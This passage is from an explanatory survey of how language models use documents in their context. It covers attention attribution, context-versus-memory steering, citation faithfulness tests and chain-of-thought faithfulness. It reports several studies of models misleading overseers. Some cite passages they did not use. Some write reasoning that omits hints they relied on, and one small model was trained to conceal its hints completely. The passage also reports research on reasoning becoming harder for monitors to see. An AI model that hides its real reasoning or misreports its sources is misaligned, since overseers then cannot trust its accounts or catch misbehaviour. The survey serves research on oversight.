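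Here a_i is the activity of feature *i* at the first position, b_j is the activity of feature *j* at the second, and m_ij is how strongly the head responds to that pair. The largest terms show which combinations of features drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that carried the name responded partly to names in general and partly to a feature marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the second feature from these heads' attention scores made the model stop copying "Sally" and predict common names for aunts. Researchers could test the Berlin page the same way, by removing a feature that marks "Berlin" as the name of a capital.

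Kamath and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement. They asked it whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether a banana is red. They found no clear evidence that it recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones.

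When a document conflicts with a model's memory, the model might reject a false sentence because the sentence's parts don't fit together, without first recalling the correct answer. If so, finding no trace of the correct answer in the activations wouldn't show that the model had failed to check the document.

The method still explains the score at each position separately, but attention depends on how all the scores compare. To learn why a head did not attend to a certain passage, researchers have to inspect the competing scores by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, but error nodes obscured much of how the model had identified that option as correct.

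Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to explain. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find the features that cause a head to attend to a token without first training a separate network. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead retrained models to use fewer attention connections. A version of OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its connections and predicted text almost as well as before. The circuits that explained particular tasks in the retrained models had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. A company could deploy a retrained model to make the model's use of documents easier to check, but the simpler circuits wouldn't explain an answer from the original model.

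### Heads and directions that favour the document

Research on knowledge conflicts has looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from the document or from memory. Qinan Yu and others (2023) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on prompts containing false statements about capital cities. They found some attention heads that promoted the city in the prompt and others that promoted the memorised one. Francesco Ortu and others (2024) also searched for such heads. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) write in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that changing the heads gave both teams only limited control over the model's answer.

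The division into "context heads" and "memory heads" is unstable. Li and colleagues showed that a head's role in Gemma-2b can reverse when a coherent paragraph replaces a single false sentence. For example, disabling one head raised the probability of the answer given in the context by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. A head that carries information from the context in one test may therefore do something different when the document is longer.

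Minder and colleagues looked instead for the point where a model selects which source to follow. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow an instruction either to rely on the context or to ignore it. The prompt stated that the capital of France is London, then gave one of the two instructions and the question. The model answered "London" when told to rely on the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it. They then patched the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

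Other pairs of runs tested where the answers themselves entered. The runs in one pair differed in whether the context named London or Rome, and those in another differed in whether the question was about France or Italy. Answers from both context and memory mostly entered at later layers, and layer 24 seemed essential for both. This suggests that the model first selected a source and then retrieved the corresponding answer.

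The researchers next searched for a single direction in the activation at layer 16 that represented this choice. If *u* is a vector of length one in that direction, they replaced the activation *h* with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

This removes whatever *h* contained along *u* and puts a chosen amount *c* in its place. The researchers set *c* to 6 to make the model follow the context and to −6 to make it use memory. Without written instructions, the fine-tuned model gave both the context's answer and its own, each when required, in 83% of cases, compared with 95% when it had instructions and no intervention. With the same direction, the version without fine-tuning reached 73%, though it did much worse with written instructions alone. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

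The finding shows that a simple change can control which source these models follow, but it is less informative about how they choose without being told which to use. Models that followed the instructions better also had more clearly separated values along *u* for the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908, but every prompt in that comparison contained an explicit instruction. If memory and the context agreed, a value that favours the context would not show that the answer came from the context.

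*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, January 2026) built a similar direction without using instructions. The direction was the difference between the average activations for sentences that made a false claim about the subject of a question and for sentences that mentioned the false answer in an unrelated remark. Adding it to the activations at the false answer made the model rely less on the context. On questions from the PopQA dataset, a false but authoritative sentence had reduced Gemma2-2B's correct answers to nearly zero. The intervention restored them to 66%, but a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, recovered only to 25%.

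Subtracting the difference instead made the models copy names from sentences they would otherwise have ignored. This took about a tenth of the strength needed to restore recall and worked at several places in the input. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer's own tokens and made the models' text less fluent. So it seems easier to make these models copy from a document than to stop them. Making a model copy from a page is therefore weak evidence about whether it was copying from that page before the intervention.

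### When other components compensate

Patching and ablation can mislead when other parts of a model, such as the backup heads mentioned earlier, take over from the disabled one. Researchers call this *self-repair*. If disabling the head that copies "Berlin" from the page causes another head to copy it instead, the answer stays the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first head played no role.

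Kamath and colleagues suspect that this happened in the Aunt Sally experiment. To stop the model copying the name, they had to change the attention scores of roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to get the same effect. They think that when one head stops attending to the name, another in a later layer starts.

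The standard reply to this objection is to freeze the rest of the model, which matches Hitchcock's test for an active causal route, though it puts the model in a state that might never occur naturally. Freezing is appropriate for finding out which heads carried the fact, because it prevents the other heads from compensating. It is not appropriate for finding out whether the answer would have changed without those heads, because in practice the model would compensate.

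Measuring the answer's score also helps, since compensation may be incomplete even when the answer stays the same. If the score for "Berlin" falls from 6 to 5 and its nearest rival has 2, the model still answers "Berlin", but the lower score shows that there was an effect.

Changing several components at once doesn't always solve the problem. With a false paragraph in the context, Gemma-2b gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Li and colleagues disabled the attention heads that raised this probability most when disabled individually. Disabling one head increased it to 0.12 and disabling three increased it to 0.24, but disabling ten increased it only to 0.14. They attribute the drop after three heads to earlier changes altering the input to later heads. To address this, they run the model twice. They save the chosen heads' outputs from an unmodified first run, then add scaled copies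 of those outputs during the second.

### A route that only the patch opens

Patching a single direction can also create an effect that neither original run contained. Sharkey and colleagues include this among the field's "interpretability illusions", citing a 2023 paper by Aleksandar Makelov and others.

Suppose, for example, that part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the page names Berlin and −1 when it names Munich, but no later part of the model uses this number. The second is 0 in both runs, but making it negative would move the answer towards Munich. This part of the activation is therefore (1, 0) in the Berlin run and (−1, 0) in the Munich run, and neither number helps carry the city's name to the answer.

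Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers change equally. The Berlin activation's component in that direction is (0.5, 0.5), and the Munich activation's is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing one with the other gives

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, so the answer moves towards Munich. This happens because the patch has activated a route that was dormant in both runs, which the researcher could mistake for the way the page affects the answer. A search for the direction that changes the answer most could easily select this one.

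One check is to patch the whole activation. In the example, this would change (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and have no effect, which would expose the illusion. Another check is to patch only the part of the direction that later components use. This is practical in the middle of an MLP, where only a single table of weights uses the numbers, but harder in the residual stream, which many later components use in different ways.

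Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied to Makelov's team in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that seem reasonable. They attributed the examples found in real models to the way the team had trained and tested the directions. The arithmetic above isn't in dispute, but their reply means that finding an unused component in a direction is not enough to dismiss that direction.

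A search of this kind found Minder and colleagues' direction at layer 16. Patching whole attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 also switched the model's answers, so those layers carried the choice between context and memory. But this doesn't show that the model normally represents the choice along the direction the search found. The strong correlation with performance doesn't show this either, because an illusory direction can also have different values in the two runs, as the diagonal does here.

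### Long documents and reasoning in several steps

Most of these experiments ask for a name that a sentence states outright, whereas a model analysing a contract or a patient's history has to find several relevant facts and combine them. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) notes that research on conflicts between context and memory is still mostly limited to question answering, and extends it to writing code.

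Minder and colleagues' tests suggest that their results apply better to copying than to reasoning. In one task, the context redefined a number, for example by stating that 5 = 9, and the model had to calculate (5 + 1)/2. The answer is normally 3, but it is 5 under the new definition. The fine-tuned model did much worse on such problems than on the facts it had trained on. The models generally found it easier to follow the context when it stated the final answer than when it changed only one step. The researchers call for more work on how models use context within a chain of reasoning.

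Even for single facts, whether a model follows the document or its memory depends heavily on details of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. They also inserted a passage about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, Pythia-2.8B gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of passage made the false answer less common. A mechanism found with a short prompt may therefore not be the one that operates when the same sentence appears in a long document.

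Some indirect evidence suggests that combining facts depends on having the text in the input. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that when retrieved documents are converted into model parameters, the largest changes occur around the MLPs in deeper layers. Models given evidence only in this form were much worse at combining facts from several passages than models that could read the text. This is consistent with attention playing a large part in combining those facts, and attention is also the hardest part of the computation to explain with attribution graphs.

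Length also creates practical problems. An attribution graph for a short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after researchers remove the less important ones. Verbalisers also need a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Researchers can examine selected parts, but they then need a way to tell which parts matter.

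Each graph also explains only one output token. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the graph for the final answer may lead back to a sentence in that reasoning. To reach the document, a researcher would need further graphs for the important words in that sentence, and perhaps for earlier sentences that influenced them. Each additional graph has its own error nodes, so an unbroken trace becomes less likely with each step.

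## The model's own account: citations and written reasoning

Reading a model's own account of its answer, in its citations or written reasoning, is much easier than tracing how information moves through its layers, but the account may not be true. Researchers have tested this mainly by changing the input and checking whether the account changes as it should.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

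A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the passage also helped produce the sentence. Anyone can check correctness by reading the passage, and developers often have a second model do it. Wallat and colleagues point out that most evaluations of cited answers have checked only correctness, because checking faithfulness requires evidence about how the model arrived at the sentence.

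If a model recalls "Berlin" and then attaches a page that supports it, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. A model can also draw on a source that doesn't support its answer. In the ContextCite example about Antarctica, the model gave an August temperature as a January one. A citation to the article's sentence about that temperature would have been incorrect, even though the mistake came from that sentence. Wallat and colleagues would not call such a citation faithful, but a user tracing the wrong answer to its source would want it.

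Some systems write the answer first and then run a separate search for documents that support it. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the cited documents cannot have affected the answer. Other systems write the citations along with the answer, so their citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should either cite itself or give no citation.

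They also derive two conditions that every faithful citation must meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement in a different way. This is hard to check from outside, because a model that falls back on its memory may write the same sentence. Second, if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. An investigator can check this by comparing outputs.

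### The planting test

The test of the second condition plants a few words from the model's own answer in a passage that has nothing to do with it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated and improved the test, and give this example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model received five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Its instructions were to use only the passages and to end each sentence with one citation. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
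2. The researchers copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of passage 4. That passage summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. They ran the model again with the same prompt and the altered passage.
4. They found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one and checked its citation.

The model named Ledger again but now cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in the input. A reader who checked passage 4 would find the words of the answer there and might well accept the citation.

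Wallat and colleagues first ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They planted words in three kinds of passage and counted how often the model cited the altered passage, excluding cases where the original statement did not reappear. The model cited 12% of the altered passages that came from random documents, 57% of those it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else.

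These counts don't show how often the model would have cited the same passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control run without the planted words:

attributable rate = share that cite the passage with the planted words − share that cite it without them

The second share must be zero for a relevant passage that the model had not cited. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because the researchers had it always pick its most probable next token. The researchers had to measure the second share for passages swapped in from unrelated questions, which the models cited in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

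The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The researchers had picked these passages because they were cited, so without the planted words the model cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time. After planting, it cited them somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would suggest widespread post-rationalisation without the control for comparison. If one counts only citations attached to the sentence that the planted words came from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

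Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses relevant passages that the model had not cited. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates on four sets of questions, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Dataset | Source of passages | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Wikipedia | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) |

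The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, although the model, the prompt and the scoring were the same. RAGTruth's passages are web text and its answers are longer, but four datasets aren't enough to tell which difference matters. A rate measured on one collection of documents is a poor predictor of how the same model will cite another.

All these rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. The new control can't explain the gap, since it subtracts nothing here. The two studies used different models and chose the planted words differently. Command R+ also wrote an answer without citations first and then one with them, which seems likely to encourage attaching sources afterwards.

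### Search agents rewarded for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also used three open search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, to test whether training a model to search for evidence makes its citations more faithful. The agents' developers had trained each one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known correct answer and rewards a match. R-Search's training also rewarded some steps of its search, but none of the agents' training rewarded citing the passage the agent had used.

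| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons with the base model, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, which was worse by 3.0 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search was also somewhat worse on the other three datasets, but not significantly, and the RAGTruth difference was no longer significant when citations were counted more loosely.

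The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points or more. On NQ and HAGRID, a drop that large would halve the base model's rate, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement from training. On RAGTruth, no agent could have improved by 7 points, because the base model's rate was below 3%. The results do rule out the possibility that learning to find right answers largely eliminated the problem.

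The researchers turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, picked by a keyword search. This kept the evidence equal but took the agents out of the setting they were trained in. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have run another search. An agent that chooses its own queries might also cite differently. Each agent had been fine-tuned on search data as well as trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

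### What the planting test can detect

When four stray words change which passage the model cites, the model is choosing its citations at least partly by matching words. Its original citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from, since matching words would have led to the same passage whatever the source. But the test doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article in both runs and cited the wrong passage in the second.

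A citation that stays the same doesn't show that the passage produced the answer either. A model could recall Ledger from memory, then cite a passage whose meaning fits and ignore the four stray words. It would pass the test every time while post-rationalising every citation. So a rate of 14% on NQ doesn't mean that the other 86% of the citations were faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another doubt about their test. The added words put part of the answer in passage 4, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They haven't checked by hand how many cases fit this explanation. They also always added the words at the end of the passage, so the test can't separate the effect of the words from any tendency to cite text in that position.

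Replacing the actor's name in the supporting passage with another would test more directly whether the passage produced the answer. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article, the citation would be wrong. An investigator has to test citations and answers separately, because one can change without the other, as Jain and Vedam found when they duplicated passages.

### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

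In Khan and Bhuyan's format, the citation comes at the end of its sentence, too late to have influenced the claim. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can attend to every word of it while answering, so the chain could be part of the process it describes. This makes it more promising evidence than a citation, though it might leave out what mattered most.

Miles Turpin and others tested this in 2023 by adding biasing material to prompts, and Wallat and colleagues modelled their citation test on that work. The best-known later version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or the answer placed in what looked like the file's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option,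 the hint had probably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both did so less often on the harder of the two sets of questions. Further reinforcement learning for right answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one. That fits the result for the search agents, whose rewards also didn't depend on where an answer came from.

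A hint is external context, so these experiments directly test whether a model accurately reports its use of evidence. But they may exaggerate the problem for ordinary documents. Several of the hints were things a model should not rely on, such as a leaked answer, and a model may have learned to write reasoning that looks respectable. It is probably less likely to omit a blood test that a doctor asked it to consider. The two models tested also date from early 2025.

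*Thought Branches* (2025) later examined how an unmentioned hint takes effect. It generated many continuations of a chain of thought from different points and compared the distributions of reasoning instead of studying a single chain. It found that such hints influence the chain subtly and cumulatively, and that the influence persists even if the hint is removed. Presumably each sentence leans slightly towards the hinted option and pushes later sentences the same way.

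ContextCite has difficulty with evidence that the model has already copied into its own text, and the same difficulty arises with evidence that influenced the text but is never mentioned in it. If an investigator deletes a referral letter but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it, the letter may seem not to have mattered. To measure the letter's full effect, the investigator has to delete it and let the model write its reasoning again, preferably many times.

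Developers can also train a model to conceal its use of hints completely. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that left them out. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. Nobody could have learned from that reasoning that the hints raised its accuracy by 60 percentage points. The experiment shows that such concealment is possible, but not how often it arises in models that weren't trained for it.

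Training a model to write more faithful reasoning may not help either. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning, but the model complied only on the surface. It wrote long, strategic-looking chains, but their content often had no causal effect on its answers.

### Changing one step of the reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on written reasoning by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Kang, Musker and two colleagues at Brown University did this and found that the change itself can alter how the model reaches its answer (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026, submitted to the COLM 2026 conference). They studied how OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers. The model can sometimes do such sums without written steps, so it might not be using the steps it writes to get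 the answer.

The researchers generated 256 chains with identical wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. In the first experiment, they changed one digit, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and looked at what the model wrote next. It should write 641 if it was adding the numbers in front of it, or 541 if it already had the right sum from elsewhere.

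On average, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time. Even near the end, where it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied the changed sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. When it gave the original sum, it must have got it from somewhere other than the line it appeared to be copying.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a change and then let the model write freely. They labelled 60 of the results by hand and had another model label all 3,072:

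| What GPT-OSS-20B did after the change | By hand | By a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error look deliberate, then gave the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer without accounting for the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one example from the third row, an error turned 252 + 175 into a sum that began "252 + 500", and the model continued with "− 325", which gave the correct total. Kang and colleagues treat the last two rows as justification of an answer the model already had. The two sets of labels divide these cases differently between the two rows, but the combined totals are similar, at 23% and 22%.

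The first row is harder to interpret because two different processes could have produced the same words. The model may have checked the step and found the mistake, which would be genuine reasoning, or it may have noticed that the step wouldn't lead to the answer it already had.

The model often detected the changes, so the researchers suspected that detecting them made it stop relying on the written step. They tested this on one step, the second addition, by patching activations at different layers instead of changing the text. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model use the changed number, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original sum in place. The researchers think an early change gives the model time to detect the problem and bypass it, whereas a late one comes after its answer is already determined.

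For a more direct test, they controlled the model's attention. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums, once without any changes and once with a changed digit. Then they ran the 256 chains with a changed digit, either leaving attention free or forcing the model to use one of the recorded patterns:

| Attention during the run | Followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
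| Fixed to patterns from unchanged sums | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from changed sums | 14.7% |

The last row shows that fixing the attention produced the effect only when the pattern came from a run with no error. When the model found an error, it apparently shifted its attention away from the faulty number. So in ordinary runs it probably relies on this written step much more than the 21.1% suggests.

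The 73.3% doesn't measure ordinary reliance either, because it comes from a model that was shown an error and couldn't attend elsewhere, which never happens in normal use. Backup heads posed a similar problem in earlier studies, but they kept the model doing the same job by other means. Here the test changes whether the written steps are a true account of how the model got its answer, which matters to users.

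These results come from one simple task, although the team also ran the first two experiments on DeepSeek-R1. They suggest a precaution for tests with documents. Suppose a model copies a potassium level from a patient's record into its reasoning, and an investigator changes the number only in the reasoning. The model can detect the mismatch with the record and use the original number, which would make the reasoning appear to have no effect on the answer. Changing the number in both places would remove the mismatch, although the model might still treat the new value as implausible.

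*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes a related measurement, which is to edit or remove the written reasoning while keeping the evidence fixed, then test whether the evidence becomes more or less likely to support the final answer. That would show whether writing the reasoning helps an agent give answers its evidence supports, even if the written steps don't describe all of the model's internal computation.

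### Reasoning that the model does not write down

The more reasoning a model can do internally, the less it needs to write down. Models' ability to reason internally grew quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before release, notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseers now typically have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

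One of its measurements used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

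*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

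The main cause seems to be general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models at OpenAI reason better without written steps as their *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text after its initial training, so every developer tries to lower it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of this correlation and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

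Some design changes have the same effect. According to a news report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This allows more steps of reasoning before the model has to write anything. The Next Web reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that AI safety researchers have noticed that Astra seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

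This weakens the inference that a model didn't use a document if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. If a model from 2024 had to combine six entries in a patient's history and its reasoning mentioned only four, it had probably neglected the other two. A model that can do the equivalent of half an hour's work internally might have used all six and written about only four. However, the tests show only what models can do when they are prevented from writing, and a model that is free to write may still write down most of its reasoning.

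### When a task is too hard without writing

The best argument that written reasoning can still be informative comes from how transformers work. As a model processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layers can return to the first ones only if the model writes it down and reads it back as a new token. If a task needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results, so changing the text should change the answer.

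There is evidence that written reasoning can affect what a model does. Kang and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others (2025) that found chains of thought more likely to matter causally on harder tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and final outputs. A monitor would not get that advantage if the reasoning were unrelated to the model's behaviour.

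Documents have another advantage over sums because they can contain details that a model is unlikely to guess. If a model's written reasoning quotes a potassium level of 6.1 and that number appears only in the patient's record, the model almost certainly got it from the record. This doesn't show whether the recommended treatment depended on the number, but an investigator can test that by changing the number in both the record and the written reasoning.

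But a task can require written reasoning without requiring the model to write down what the investigator wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary chains of thought with several levels of necessity. It also distinguishes questions about *process*, such as which steps the model took, from questions about *influence*, such as why it gave a certain answer. A model may have to write out a long dose calculation to finish it, but it may choose which weight in the record to start from in a single step, without needing to write down the reason.

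Kang and colleagues similarly argue that, for hard problems in general, each step of a long chain of reasoning is much easier than the whole, so a model may still work out a step internally and write a justification for it afterwards. Astra's results also mean that fewer tasks now require written reasoning, and many everyday uses of a document never required it. Finding one value in a record and repeating it takes very little reasoning, so a doctor can't conclude that the model ignored the record just because its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

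## Whether the evidence was given the right weight

A model may give a document too much or too little weight even if its activations encode the document, an investigator has traced how the document changed the answer, and the model has cited the document truthfully. Judging the weight requires a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and the usual standard is Bayes' rule.

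### Copying, ignoring and weighing

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. When evidence arrives, the odds should change as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of the claim before and after considering the evidence. The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

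Suppose a doctor thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and then an allergy test comes back negative. If a negative result is 8 times likelier in a patient without the allergy, the likelihood ratio is 1/8:

4/1 × 1/8 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of one third, so the allergy is now less likely than not. But a doctor who treated such patients as safe would be wrong for one in three of them.

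Suppose also that a positive result is 8 times likelier in a patient with the allergy. Here are three models that all start at 80%:

| | Ignores the test | Copies the test | Follows Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of allergy after a negative result | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Probability of allergy after a positive result | 80% | 100% | 97% |
| Effect of substituting one result for the other | 0 points | 100 points | 64 points |

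The model that ignores the result and the model that copies it both give it the wrong weight, but tests of context use would catch only the first. The copier encodes the result, its answer depends on the result, an investigator could trace how the result reaches the answer, and its citation would be faithful. A substitution test would even rank the copier above the model that reasons correctly, because changing the result changes the copier's answer more.

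If five pages merely repeat one press release, a model should count them as one piece of evidence. Once the press release exists, the copies are equally likely to appear whether or not its claim is true, so they should not change the odds further.

### An instruction that settles the weight in advance

Many retrieval systems tell the model to answer only from the documents, which leaves it no weighing to do. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured what this costs. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B received three passages with each question and had to answer only from them, or reply that it did not have enough information. Each condition had 147 runs:

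| What the model received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| True passages about something else | 0% | 100% |

The model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with relevant ones. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but output "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant page. With irrelevant passages, it declined to answer every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory.

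The run without passages needed a different instruction, to answer from the model's own knowledge. Some of the six-point gap may therefore come from the freedom to answer rather than the absence of passages. The gap is also only about three questions, in a set of 49 that includes duplicates. The result with irrelevant passages is much clearer because that run used the standard instruction.

Fasolino also altered passages after the search had found them, by swapping names or numbers or inserting a "not". Of the questions that the model had answered correctly from unaltered passages, it got 36% wrong or refused to answer them when one passage was false, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. Many of these failures were refusals. With three false passages, the model repeated a planted falsehood in only 15% of runs, and across the experiment more than half of the answers that repeated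 a falsehood also declined to commit.

Fasolino concludes that the context replaced the model's memory rather than competing with it. That fits the results for irrelevant passages well, and it means the model's memory offered no protection against false ones. But the questions were about famous people and places, so retrieval had little to add. It would presumably look much better on facts outside the model's training.

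### Whether models trust reliable sources more

Without such an instruction, the model itself determines how much to trust a source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news site had given a certain figure, and then asked for its answer again. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers measured by combining published ratings.

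The models showed almost no sign of trusting reliable sites more. The correlation between how far a model revised its answers and how reliable the site was came to at most 0.06 for any model. When two sites made the same claim, the models revised further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, but still very little. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

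The models did have some information about which sites were reliable. When the researchers had them rate each site before revising, their ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41, and their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So part of the problem is that models don't use this information unless someone prompts them to assess the source. But a site with a poor record on politics might be accurate about teacher numbers in Angola, so nobody can say exactly how much its rating should matter here.

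Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided that uncertainty by telling the model how accurate the source was. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If it picks option X, the likelihood ratio for X is *r* divided by (1 − *r*)/3, so Bayes' rule requires

change in log odds of X = ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

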